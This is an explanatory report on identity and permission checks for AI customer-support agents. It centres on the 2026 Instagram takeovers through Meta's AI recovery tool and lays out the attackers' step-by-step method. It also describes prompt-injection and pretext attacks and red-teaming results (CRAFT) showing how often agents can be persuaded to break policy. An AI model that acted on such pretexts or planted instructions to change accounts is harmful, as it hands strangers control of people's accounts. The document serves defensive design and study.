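# Authentication and authorization failures in AI customer-support agents

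## Who is asking, and what they may do: the two checks behind a support agent

A customer-support agent is a language model that talks to a company's customers and can call some of the company's internal functions. Unlike a chatbot that can only answer questions, it can also look up an order, issue a refund, change the email address on an account or send a password reset. A human employee who does the same work is called a support worker.

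These functions make the agent useful, but they also create the risk. Software that can change the email address on one customer's account can usually change it on every customer's account, and whoever controls that address can then reset the password. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* reports that in April and May 2026 attackers hijacked 20,225 accounts through Meta's AI-assisted recovery system. To prevent this kind of loss, a company's software has to check who is asking and, separately, whether that person may have what they ask for before the agent acts.

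### How a chat message becomes a change to an account

A tool is a function that the model can use, such as "send password reset" or "look up order". A tool call is one use of a tool with its values filled in, such as the account, the address or the amount of money.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent uses tools. A host program, which is the ordinary software around the model, gives the model a description of each tool. The model reads those descriptions along with the chat and writes a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The host runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which may use it to choose the next step. The host makes each call, usually with a credential that belongs to the company, so the model never accesses the customer database directly.

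When a signed-in customer changes their email address on a well-built website, the site takes the account from the session, its record that this browser has signed in, so the customer can't specify a different account. With a support agent, the model often fills in the account from the conversation, and the agent's call reaches the database under the company's credential no matter who made the request.

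In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), one retail support function takes an email address and returns a customer identifier. Another takes a customer identifier and returns the customer's record, with name, address, payment methods and orders. Both inputs are plain strings, and neither function takes the identity of the person in the chat as an input. Any check that the record belongs to that person has to happen in other software.

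### Authentication and authorization

Authentication means establishing who is making a request. Authorization means deciding whether that person may do this particular thing to this particular account.

The distinction between authentication and authorization is much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a guard at the door. The guard needs to know which users may enter, and each user needs a reliable way to prove who they are. In one of the paper's examples, an airline reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers the agent can name, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for their flights. The system therefore has to check each agent's permissions as well as their identity.

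Authorization can be written as a function, *allow(person, action, account)*, which returns yes or no. Authentication supplies only the person. Owen can prove that he is Owen and still not be allowed to use Ruth's account. Software can also correctly apply a sound rule, such as letting Ruth change the email on her own account, when the person it has identified as Ruth is someone else. Surapani and colleagues note that with sign-in standards such as OpenID Connect, which let one service confirm a user's identity to another, an agent may identify the user correctly and still go beyond what that user asked it to do.

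### One request, four cases

Imagine an online shop that sells kitchen equipment. Its support agent has tools to look up a customer, look up an order, issue a refund, send a password reset, and change the email on an account. All five use a single company credential that can read and write every customer's record. Ruth is a customer with a personal account and a trade account for her café. Owen is another customer. In each of the following cases, someone asks the agent to change the email on an account.

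A stranger opens the chat and claims to be a customer named Ruth. The agent asks for her email address and postcode, which he has copied from a discarded invoice, then accepts him as Ruth and changes the email address on her personal account to his. He asks for a password reset, and the link arrives in his inbox. This is an account takeover, in which someone other than the owner gains control of an account. Authentication failed because the agent misidentified the person asking. The authorization check was right that Ruth may change this address, but it relied on that misidentification.

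Researchers use much the same identity test as the shop. Under the retail policy in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that deal with users and tools, the agent identifies customers by email address, or by name and zip code. *τ-Voice* (2026) has the same rule for agents that speak. The benchmarks protect no real accounts, so their designers had little reason to demand more, but a company that copied the policy would accept facts that couriers and former partners know. Both policies also require the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit yes before making it. This catches misunderstandings but doesn't stop a stranger, who would also say yes.

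Owen, by contrast, signs in with his own password, so the shop has correctly identified him, but he gives the agent Ruth's account number. If the model copies that number into the tool call and the host runs it, authentication has worked but authorization has failed, because nothing compared the account in the call with the person signed in. The failure is the same whether Owen is a thief or mistyped a digit. The *τ-bench* policy correctly limits the agent to helping one user per conversation and requires it to refuse requests that concern anyone else. But this rule is text in the model's instructions, so it holds only as long as the model follows it.

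Next, Ruth signs in and asks for a new email on her café's trade account. Trade customers buy on credit, and the shop requires a support worker to see a signed form before the email on a trade account changes, so no customer may do this by chat. If the agent makes the change anyway, authorization has failed over the action, even though Ruth is signed in to her own account. Some shops might bar customers from changing the email on any account by chat. The retail agent in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) may change only the default shipping address in a customer's profile.

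Finally, Ruth asks for a new email on her personal account. The session and the account are hers and the shop permits the change, so both checks pass and the tool should run. The shop may still want a step-up check, which requires stronger proof of identity before a sensitive action. For example, it could send a code to the address already on file, in case somebody else has picked up Ruth's unlocked laptop. If she passes that too, the agent would be wrong to refuse.

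*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated business systems, makes similar distinctions in its retail flow. A wrong PIN leads to rejection with no change to the data, and so does a request involving another user's cart. A separate policy gate handles requests such as returning an order that has already been returned. Testers need all of these cases, because trying only wrong PINs doesn't show what happens when a customer with the right PIN asks for another customer's cart.

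### The confused deputy

Owen's case is an example of a problem that Hardy (1988) described in *The Confused Deputy* with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates code into something a machine can run, was stored in a system directory. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in the system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there.

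The company's billing file was in that directory too. A user learned the file's name and told the compiler to write the debugging output there. The operating system checked that the compiler had a valid licence and allowed the write, so the compiler overwrote the billing data.

A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than its user and is led to use that authority for the user. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the company's licence. The compiler had no way to indicate which of the two should apply to a given file. The shop's agent is in the same position. Owen's account number corresponds to the file name, and the company credential corresponds to the licence.

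Hardy also considers the obvious fixes and finds problems with each. The compiler could refuse any file in the system directory, but some users might have legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and the list would need updating whenever someone added another. The rules for opening a file grew until they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. The engineers then let the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

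Hardy favours fixing this with a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user hands over a capability instead of a file name, and cannot hand over one he doesn't have. For the shop, this would mean giving the agent a reference to the signed-in customer's account at the start of the chat, so the model would not fill in an account number.

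Hardy notes that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone added the licence. Companies that connect an agent to existing systems face the same risk. The shop's email function is safe behind the settings page, where the session fixes the account. Without any change to its code, it becomes dangerous once the agent can call it with the company credential and any account number.

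The analogy covers only part of the problem, though, because nobody at Tymshare pretended to be someone else. A capability would stop Owen but not the stranger, because the shop would give the stranger Ruth's capability as soon as it accepted him as Ruth.

Agents can also become confused deputies through prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was only meant to read. For instance, a product review or an attached document might contain an instruction to issue a refund. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a failure to keep instructions separate from content. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a way around authorization, in which outside text gains the human user's authority. The four cases at the shop involve no injection, since the stranger and Owen ask the agent directly.

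### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles for protecting information, and two of them apply directly to support agents.

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when a question arises about the misuse of a privilege. If the shop wants its agent only to answer questions about deliveries, the agent needs to read orders but doesn't need the email tool. Without that tool, the agent couldn't put a new address on Ruth's account, whether it was talking to Owen or the stranger.

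Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority," during recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. The principle requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, so it depends on authentication. Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of designs that remember the result of an earlier check. This shortcut is tempting in a support chat, where the customer proves who she is in her first message and the software can then treat every later request as approved, even one about somebody else's account.

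For an agent, complete mediation means per-call authorization, in which a system outside the model checks each tool call and its values before the call runs. Surapani and colleagues argue that authorization should be decided when each call is made, because a broad credential issued at the start of a task does not establish whether the user is entitled to a particular action.

The shop needs both principles. If it wants its agent to change email addresses for all customers, the agent will need access to all their accounts over the course of a day, so trimming its general permissions won't stop Owen. Something has to check the call or limit the agent to one customer's account during each chat. But a check may have a bug, and then the damage depends on how much the agent is able to do.

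Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of information security while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". One plausible reason is that an administrator can remove a permission once, whereas checking every access takes engineering work wherever access happens.

### Excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of software risks, including one for applications built on language models. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in that list, defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, regardless of why the model malfunctioned. It gives three root causes, and a system may have more than one.

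An agent has excessive functionality when it has tools its job doesn't require. In one of OWASP's examples, a developer wants an agent to read documents and picks an extension that can also modify and delete them. In another, a team tries an extension, drops it for a better one and leaves the old one available to the agent.

A tool has excessive permissions when it has more access to other systems than it needs. In one of OWASP's examples, a tool that should only read a database connects with an identity that can also insert and delete data. In another, which is close to the invented shop, a tool that should serve one user connects through a privileged account with access to every user's files.

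Excessive autonomy means that high-impact actions go ahead without independent confirmation, as when an extension deletes a user's documents without asking. For a support agent, it matters who confirms the action, because if it is unclear whether the person in the chat is Ruth, that person's approval doesn't show that they are.

Much of this is least privilege under a newer name. In its catalogue of software weaknesses, MITRE lists "Excessive Agency" under *CWE-250* as an alternate term for running at a higher privilege level than necessary. MITRE mentions functionality and permissions there, but not autonomy.

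The risk rose from sixth place to third in the August 2026 edition of the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly. Zenity backs the project, but his advice to limit what a fooled agent can reach is sound for a support desk.

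The concept is less useful for authentication. OWASP recommends that tools act in the context of the specific user, and in its example the user signs in first. This relies on the sign-in having identified the right person. An agent with one tool, the narrowest possible permission and a confirmation step will still give a stranger access to Ruth's account if the stranger passes as Ruth.

### Why account recovery is the hard case

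Account recovery is the procedure for regaining access to an account after being locked out. Saltzer and Schroeder describe authentication as a guard who demands a match between something he knows and something the requester possesses. In recovery, the requester can't provide the match because she has forgotten her password or lost the phone that received her codes. A thief who never had the password or phone can make the same claim.

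When a customer cannot sign in, most services send a reset link or code to the recovery address, which is an email address or phone number on file. Anyone can request a link for a customer's account, but only someone who can open the customer's inbox can use it. This works as long as the address stays the same. If someone who cannot sign in asks for a new recovery address, they are asking the company to replace its last remaining proof of the customer's identity with an address they chose.

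Saltzer and Schroeder describe the general form of this problem. To find out whether a user called O'Hara can reach a file, they write, one must also ask whether he can change the record of who may reach it, and then whether he can change who may change that record. An auditor who checks only whether strangers can open Ruth's account directly will miss any who could get in by first changing her recovery address.

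At the invented shop, Ruth might report a lost phone and a dead inbox and ask to change the email address on her account. The stranger might send the same message. A step-up check that sends a code to the old address would stop both of them.

The problem is worse after an account takeover. The thief now controls the password and recovery address, so the real owner looks like a stranger in the support chat while the thief matches the company's records of the customer.

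Turning away everyone whose identity is in doubt would protect accounts from strangers, but it would also leave locked-out owners without help. NAAG's *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (2024), from the association of US state attorneys general, quotes an owner locked out of an Instagram business account who tried the help-center forms and wrote to the company but got no answer. New York's attorney general alone received 73 complaints about takeovers on Meta's platforms in 2019, and the letter says the problem has kept getting worse since. Saltzer and Schroeder would count these lockouts as security failures too, because they list an intruder keeping an authorized user out as a separate violation from the theft and alteration of data.

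## The Instagram takeovers of 2026: which check was missing

Like the stranger at the invented shop, the people who took over Instagram accounts in the spring of 2026 had not signed in, and they asked a support agent for help with accounts that belonged to others. Meta, which owns Instagram, had to explain to US state authorities what had gone wrong. Its explanation is short and doesn't describe the system's architecture, and press reports contradict it and each other on several points.

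### From launch to shutdown

Meta announced in December 2025 that it was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook. The announcement, *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), also listed changes to account recovery. Meta's systems had become better at recognising a user's usual device and familiar locations, and a locked-out user could now record a selfie video as optional extra proof of identity.

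The assistant went live on March 19, 2026. At the launch Meta (2026) promised replies typically in under five seconds and help with account problems "from start to finish". The assistant could reset passwords and update profile settings on Facebook, and Meta planned to add such actions on Instagram later. Meta had also begun offering it to people who could not log in to either service, starting with "select cases in the US and Canada". These people are harder to serve safely because they have no session, so the software has to rely on them to say which account is theirs.

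In the launch post, Meta also presented AI as a defence against takeovers. It described a system that had caught one by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looks harmless to a human reviewer on its own. That system was part of content enforcement, and Meta has not explained whether it also monitored accounts whose passwords the support tool had reset.

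The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists April 17 as the date of the breach and May 31 as the date of discovery, 44 days later. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that word of the takeover method spread on several Telegram channels on May 31, along with a video that claimed to show the whole procedure. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* broke the story the next day and named three prominent accounts that strangers had seized around the same time. They belonged to the Obama White House, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

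Political defacement drew the headlines, but the hackers could also make money from the accounts. Short usernames from Instagram's early years sell on a grey market, and the hackers claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total, according to Krebs on Security. Some of the famous accounts may have been hacked another way. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* noted that Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama White House account but disputed that the hackers had used this method.

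Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of June 5 to Nebraska's attorney general, is the fullest official description. It calls the system "High Touch Support", an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram. Meta wrote that on the day it identified the exploitation, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code from production and cancelled every outstanding reset link the code had generated. It then put the affected accounts behind an authentication checkpoint.

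Meta reported 20,225 affected people to Maine, 30 of them residents of that state, and 37 to Nebraska. It counted a user if someone had reset the password through the support tool, an unauthorized party had probably got in, and the account had no two-factor authentication (2FA), which asks for a second proof at login, such as a code from the owner's phone. Meta calls the result an upper bound because some of these people may have been genuine owners recovering their own accounts. SecurityWeek also reported it as an upper bound, but *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, the this week in security article that first reported the Maine filing, gave it as "at least 20,225".

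The locations of the 20,225 affected users are also unclear. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) places them all in the United States, but the Maine form gives only a total. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population, and their 67 affected users would scale to roughly 6,700 nationwide. This estimate is crude because attackers chose some accounts for their names, but it suggests that many victims were abroad.

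### The request, step by step

The best public description of the attack comes from the video that circulated among the hackers. *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) and Krebs on Security both describe the video, and their descriptions are compatible.

1. The attacker connects through a VPN, a service that makes his connection appear to come from another place, so that he seems to be near the account owner's home. Instagram's automated protections could otherwise react to an unfamiliar location.
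2. He starts a password reset for the owner's account and chooses to chat with the support assistant. He does not have to sign in.
3. He asks the assistant to link a new email address, which is his own, to the account.
4. The system sends a one-time code to the new address.
5. He types the code into the chat, and the assistant shows him a button to reset the password.
6. He sets a new password and logs in.

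The evidence for most of this is the hackers' own recording. TechCrunch independently confirmed one part of it, that the attacker's mailbox had received the code.

Meta describes steps 3 to 5 differently in its letter. A user of the tool can ask for a password reset link to be sent to "their email address". The system should have compared that address with the one on the account and rejected the request if they differed, but a bug made it skip the comparison and send the link to whatever address the person had supplied.

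So Meta mentions a link, while the reporters mention a code. These may simply be successive messages, since The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes the attacker receiving a code and then a link. A larger uncertainty is whether the system ever stored the new address on the account. The attacker asks for this in the video, but Meta mentions only the reset link. If the system did store the address, the attacker also gained a recovery address and could have reset the password again after the owner got back in. The account's change log could settle this, but Meta has not released one.

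### What the one-time code proved

Entering a one-time code shows that a person can read the inbox it was sent to. In step 4 the code went to the attacker's own inbox, so entering it showed only that the attacker could read that inbox.

Sending a code to a new address is still sensible when a signed-in customer adds that address. The session has already established whose account it is, and the code catches typing errors that would otherwise send the customer's future reset links to someone else.

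For a person who has not signed in, the code has to carry much more weight. To conclude from an inbox that this person owns this account, the company needs two facts:

- the person in the chat can read the inbox;
- the inbox is already on file for the account.

The code shows only that the person can read messages sent to the address, not that the address belongs to the account. An ordinary "forgot password" page avoids this problem because it writes only to the address on file. Here the person in the chat supplied the address, so the software had to check it. The call *send_reset(account, address)* should run only if *address* is among the addresses on file for *account*. By Meta's description, this check was missing.

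The only other evidence the video shows in the attacker's favour is the apparent location. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) connected this with Meta's statement in December that its systems had become better at recognising familiar locations. Although an unfamiliar location is a fair reason for suspicion, a familiar one proves very little, because many people live in the owner's town and anyone who knows the town can appear to be there.

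### What is inferred about the agent

Meta said the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". If so, attackers did not have to trick the language model into ignoring its instructions. The model took a kind of request it was meant to take, and ordinary software behind it let attackers take over accounts by failing to reject the address. However, Meta had an interest in describing its AI product as sound, and no outside investigator has published a check of the claim.

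The letter leaves little doubt that whatever served the chat could make the system send a working reset link for an account the requester had not signed in to, and send it to an address Meta had never seen in connection with that account. It also leaves little doubt that attackers could use the tool on at least about 20,000 accounts, if Meta's count is roughly right.

Much else about the takeovers is guesswork. The CyberSec Guru's *The Meta AI exploit*, a security blog article that other outlets relied on, states that the assistant had write access to the internal functions for attaching email addresses and resetting passwords. That would explain the video, but the article provides no document to support it. The model may have filled in the account and email address itself, as the shop's agent does, or a scripted form may have collected them while the model only handled the conversation.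 It is also unknown whether the tool used one credential for all accounts or received permission for one account at a time.

Meta's letter calls the tool High Touch Support, while reporters write about the Meta AI support assistant that launched in March. The two are very likely the same thing from the customer's side, and the Maine register's copy of Meta's notice has "Meta_AI_Support_Tool_Incident" in its file name. But Meta's *Customer support*, the assistant's product page, advertises powers such as changing contact information without making clear which of them a locked-out person could use, so it shouldn't be read as a list of what the recovery tool could do.

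### Where the reports disagree

#### Did two-factor authentication stop the attack?

The CyberSec Guru wrote that attackers bypassed 2FA entirely, and The Decoder repeated the claim. Engadget attributed a similar claim to security researchers. According to *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026), changing the email address let the attackers complete the second step themselves.

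Meta wrote that the attacker could log in only if the owner had not turned on 2FA. Krebs on Security reported that the people who released the video told their Telegram audience the same method failed against accounts with any form of 2FA. Krebs concluded that even codes sent by text message would probably have blocked it.

Meta's version is more credible. The hackers advertising the method had reason to exaggerate its reach, yet they admitted the same limit as Meta. The CyberSec Guru's evidence for a bypass is that no 2FA prompt appeared, but none would appear on an account without 2FA either.

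Meta's count of 20,225 can't settle the question because it excludes accounts with 2FA. Meta's wording also implies that attackers may have reset passwords on some of those accounts and then been stopped at login. The owners would have kept their accounts but found that their passwords no longer worked.

#### Did attackers use fake selfie videos?

According to The CyberSec Guru, some attackers faced an automated identity check and passed it with AI-generated videos of the account owner's face. This is possible, since Meta added an optional selfie video to its recovery process in 2025. But the article offers little evidence, Meta's letter doesn't mention such videos, and the process that TechCrunch and Krebs describe has no selfie step. If it happened, only some attackers needed to do it, and the main method would have worked without it.

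#### When did Meta fix the flaw?

The CyberSec Guru dates an emergency fix to the evening of Friday, May 29. Meta told the states that it discovered the problem on Sunday, May 31, and shut the tool down the same day. Its spokesperson Andy Stone announced on Monday, June 1, that the company had resolved the issue.

The Friday date is hard to reconcile with people sharing the method on Telegram on Sunday as one that worked. The same article quotes a Meta spokesperson saying there was "no breach of our systems" in an issue that let outsiders request password reset emails. That fault is milder than sending the emails to the wrong person, and Meta was filing breach notices a week later, so the quotation may well refer to a different incident.

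It is less clear whether the shutdown was complete. TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026) reported that more users said their accounts had been hacked on Tuesday, June 2, while members of a Telegram channel claimed that the method still worked and offered usernames for sale. TechCrunch couldn't tell whether all these accounts had been hacked the same way. Some owners may have noticed only on Tuesday that they had been hacked on Saturday. Others may have mistaken Meta's clean-up for an attack, because the company sent password reset emails after securing accounts on Monday, and Stone warned that some people would see unexpected notifications or security questions.

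The CyberSec Guru also reported, citing a post on X, that Meta had only hidden the feature in the app and left the underlying function reachable. In a letter three days after the Tuesday complaints, Meta said it had removed the vulnerable code path from production. Neither claim has independent confirmation. The alleged mistake is common, so anyone shutting down a tool in a hurry should test that a direct call to it fails.

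#### How early did the abuse begin?

The earliest date from an official source is April 17, given by Meta. Engadget reports that 404 Media saw Telegram messages indicating that people knew about the flaw in March. The Decoder, citing The CyberSec Guru, places the first mention in late March, which would be within days of the assistant's launch.

Both dates can be right. People may have discussed the weakness for weeks before anyone used it in a way that shows up in Meta's records, and someone selling a method has reason to make it sound well tried. Meta has not explained how it arrived at April 17. It could be the date of the first suspicious reset in the logs, the day the faulty code went live, or the earliest date the logs cover. The flaw was therefore open to abuse for at least 44 days. The section on monitoring discusses what this shows about detection.

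### Since June

Meta promised in its letter to repair the check before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery procedures across its other services. It does not appear to have announced a relaunch since. The product page still offers help to people who can't log in, but that text was the same in May and in September, so it isn't evidence of a relaunch. A later Swedish article, Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, warns that the recovery help will reach more countries, but it seems to draw on the same wording from March.

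The legal record is also thin. Meta notified at least Maine, Vermont and Nebraska on June 5. The Maine entry lists June 19 as the date of Meta's electronic notices to users and shows that the company offered no identity theft protection. No lawsuit or penalty over the takeovers seems to have become public by early October 2026. Meta's letter therefore remains the most authoritative source on the cause, though its wording has not been tested in court.

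### Four diagnoses

Commentators have variously classified the takeovers as prompt injection, a confused deputy problem, an authorization failure and an authentication failure. Each label implies a different repair. A practical way to compare the labels is to ask whether each repair alone would have stopped the attackers.

#### Prompt injection

The Decoder, following The CyberSec Guru, calls the attack "at its core" a prompt injection. The CyberSec Guru compares it to the classic database attack in which software mistakes a user's input for a command. Experts who spoke to Reuters also classify it as a prompt injection, in a report that Inside Retail republished as *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta’s AI weakness*.

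Willison (2026), in *1st June 2026*, disagreed. He has written about prompt injection for years and thought this case hardly qualified as an example. In his view, the fault was that Meta had connected a chatbot to a function that could take a person through the whole account recovery process in one go.

Willison is right under the definition used here, because the attacker was the user and made the request directly. The reported message contained no attempt to override the model's instructions. An honest account owner who had lost access to her old inbox might have written nearly the same thing.

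Even if Meta had trained the model to resist every manipulation, or had put a perfect filter for malicious instructions in front of it, the request to link a new address would have passed, because nothing in its wording was malicious. The only problem was the relation between the address and the account, and Meta had that information in its database.

Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, expected Meta to have blocked this tactic but argued that the many others can't be blocked as a class, and that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this work. This is a strong argument against letting the model decide who owns an account, which the next section discusses. It is weaker against a design in which the model only passes on a request and other software decides. Meta says it meant the tool to work this way, but the deciding software had a bug.

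#### Confused deputy

The CyberSec Guru and The Decoder also call the case a textbook confused deputy, and this label fits better. The support tool did things for an anonymous visitor that the visitor could not do directly. As with Hardy's compiler, the requester only had to name the target.

The remedy is to make the deputy act with the requester's authority instead of its own. A locked-out account owner has no more authority than an anonymous visitor, but on most websites an anonymous visitor can trigger a reset link to the address on file. A support tool limited to that power could have helped an owner who had forgotten her password, and it would have been useless to the attackers because every link would have gone to the real owner's inbox. The remedy would therefore have stopped the takeovers, provided that Meta gave the tool only the powers of an unauthenticated visitor.

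The condition matters because the remedy, like Hardy's capability at the invented shop, fails once the software has accepted a stranger as the owner. Authentication determines when someone stops being an anonymous visitor.

#### Authorization

The most forceful case for this reading is Cybersecurity Insiders' *The Meta AI Instagram Hack Wasn't About Authentication. It Was About Authorization*. It argues that the deeper failure would remain even with perfect authentication, because Meta had authorized the agent to take actions equivalent to an account takeover. *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security firm NSFOCUS, also classifies the case as an authorization flaw. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

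One remedy is to remove the agent's ability to start a reset to a new address. The agent then could not have handed over an account, however badly it misjudged the person in the chat, and the takeovers could not have happened the way they did. The vulnerability might still have remained, because Meta attributed the bug to separate code. Attackers could have exploited it through any other form or function that used that code, but whether one existed is unknown.

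However, the claim about perfect authentication goes too far. Perfect authentication would have established that none of these attackers was the owner, and no reset link would have gone out. The article does show convincingly that the agent had so much power that one mistake about identity was enough for a takeover, which is a reason to limit that power.

The article's list of linked failures is more useful than its headline. The listed failures are relying on apparent location, letting a chatbot change a user's main email address, sending a code only to the new address, and accepting that code as sufficient for a reset. Its author believes that a guardrail at any of these points would have stopped this version of the attack. That is clearly true of the last three, but for location it depends on what would have replaced it. The same VPN would have defeated a stricter location test, and an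 additional identity check for everybody would have worked only if the attacker couldn't pass it.

The authorization check that would stop Owen in the invented shop example compares the user's session with the account in the tool call. It would not have helped in the Instagram takeovers, because a locked-out person has no session to compare.

#### Authentication

Meta itself described the failure as one of authentication when it promised to fix "the authentication check". The Next Web agreed in *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot*, blaming the assistant for treating whoever it was talking to as the account's owner. It added that a human support agent would have verified the caller first.

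Nothing in the public record supports that comparison. Support workers make this mistake too. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers have long talked them into giving away accounts. A support worker whose software sent links through the same faulty code might also have relied on that software to reject a wrong address.

Meta plans to fix the flaw by checking that the supplied email address matches the account before any reset begins. This check alone would have stopped every takeover that followed the path described in the letter. The system would have refused an attacker who gave his own address. If he had given the owner's address, the link would have gone to her, and he would have needed access to her inbox, which the original method did not require.

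The disagreement over labels arises partly because this check has features of both authorization and authentication. It looks like authorization because the software determines whether a given address may receive a reset link for a given account. But control of an inbox is evidence of a person's identity only if the address passes this check. Meta's name for the check is therefore fair, and so is the complaint that a chat should not have been able to reach the reset function without it.

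The repair does not help an owner who no longer has her old inbox. She still needs another way to prove that the account is hers.

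## Why the model cannot be the check

Meta attributed the Instagram takeovers to a fault in ordinary software that should have rejected an unknown address. A company can also build a support agent with no such software. It writes a rule into the model's instructions, such as a requirement to verify customers before changing anything, and relies on the model to follow it. This is quicker than adding a check to every function, and it may work well with honest customers. It fails when someone who can get text to the agent wants it to break the rule.

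### Ways to talk an agent into a forbidden call

In a plain request, a person names an account and asks the agent to change its email address, much as the Instagram attackers did. The only deception is the claim to own the account. Nothing has checked that the account belongs to the person, and the remedy is for software to check this before the tool call runs.

A sympathetic pretext adds a reason to hurry, such as a customer who is abroad, has lost her phone and has to reach a sick relative tonight. A locked-out owner and a thief can tell the same story, so the recovery procedure should require the same proof whatever the story.

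Someone may also claim to be a manager at the company, a member of its security team or the customer's lawyer. Anyone can type this into a chat window, and no one has authenticated the role. Employees who need extra powers should get them by signing in as employees, so that nothing typed into the customer chat can grant them.

A customer can also make false claims about the case itself. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveller whose ticket can't be cancelled. He claims that he bought insurance, or that the airline cancelled the flight, and leaves out that he has changed his plans. The airline should know from its own records whether he bought insurance and whether the flight ran, so the cancellation function should read those facts there and ignore the chat.

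Planted instructions, or prompt injection, can come from someone who never opens a chat. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes a case in which an agent reads text that leads it to change the bank account that receives a merchant's payouts. The merchant may be genuine and signed in, so a check that the merchant account belongs to the person in the chat would pass. The company also needs to check the new bank account, and accept only payout destinations it has verified by some route the model can't influence.

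### The help-desk precedent

Support workers have faced most of these approaches for decades. A recent lawsuit shows how little persuasion can be enough.

Clorox sued its IT contractor Cognizant in a California court on July 22, 2025, over a 2023 cyberattack. According to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (2025), Cognizant had run Clorox's service desk since 2013. Its workers had to verify callers through MyID, an internal Clorox system, and notify the relevant people after any reset. Clorox summarised the rule as "never reset anyone's credentials without properly authenticating them first", as quoted in Cyber Daily's *Clorox sues Cognizant over 2023 cyber incident* (2025).

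The complaint includes three partial transcripts of calls. In one that Carrier Management (2025) quotes, the caller says they have no password and can't connect, and the support worker offers to provide one. The worker allegedly didn't ask for an employee number or a manager's name. The Record describes further calls that day in which the caller got second resets of both the employee's multi-factor authentication and their credentials for Okta, a sign-in service. The caller then asked the desk to change the phone number that received the employee's login codes, and the worker did.

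Clorox estimates its damages at $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it reasonably performed. The account of the calls comes from Clorox, and the transcripts are incomplete. If the account is accurate, the workers had a clear rule and a system for applying it, but the reset function worked even if no one had used that system. A rule in a model's instructions has the same weakness. The new phone number also served the same purpose for this caller as the new email address did for the Instagram attackers.

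Support workers and language models are both under pressure to be helpful. A support worker's job is to get people working again. Nakash and colleagues argue that language models tend to treat the company's policy and the customer's request as equally important, and that training that rewards helpfulness and compliance often makes this worse.

Attacking an AI agent differs from attacking a human worker mainly in that each attempt takes less effort. A phone call takes a caller with a plausible voice several minutes, and a worker who hears the same odd request twice may mention it to a colleague. A support agent can hold thousands of chats at once, and unless the company builds in some memory between chats, it handles each attempt as if it were the first. The attacker can also have another language model write the messages. Because one model serves every customer, wording that works once is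 worth trying on other accounts until the company changes something.

A model does have some advantages over a person. It doesn't get tired at the end of a shift, and the company can keep a full record of what it did.

### How often persuasion works

Nakash and colleagues at IBM Research tested whether a customer could persuade an agent to break its policy. They first ran an agent with no policy on the 50 airline tasks in the τ-bench benchmark and kept the 20 in which complying with the customer led to a forbidden action, such as cancelling a ticket that the rules don't allow a customer to cancel. Then they restored the agent's policy and had a second language model play a customer who wanted the forbidden action.

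The team's own attack system, CRAFT, has four components. One picks out the parts of the policy relevant to the request, another plans a false premise, a third lists true facts the customer should avoid mentioning, and the fourth conducts the conversation. The team compared CRAFT with cruder approaches, using GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, with four runs per task and up to 30 turns per run.

| Approach | Success on one try | Tasks where at least one of four tries succeeded |
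|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, tailored to the policy | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional appeals | 50.0% | 65.0% |
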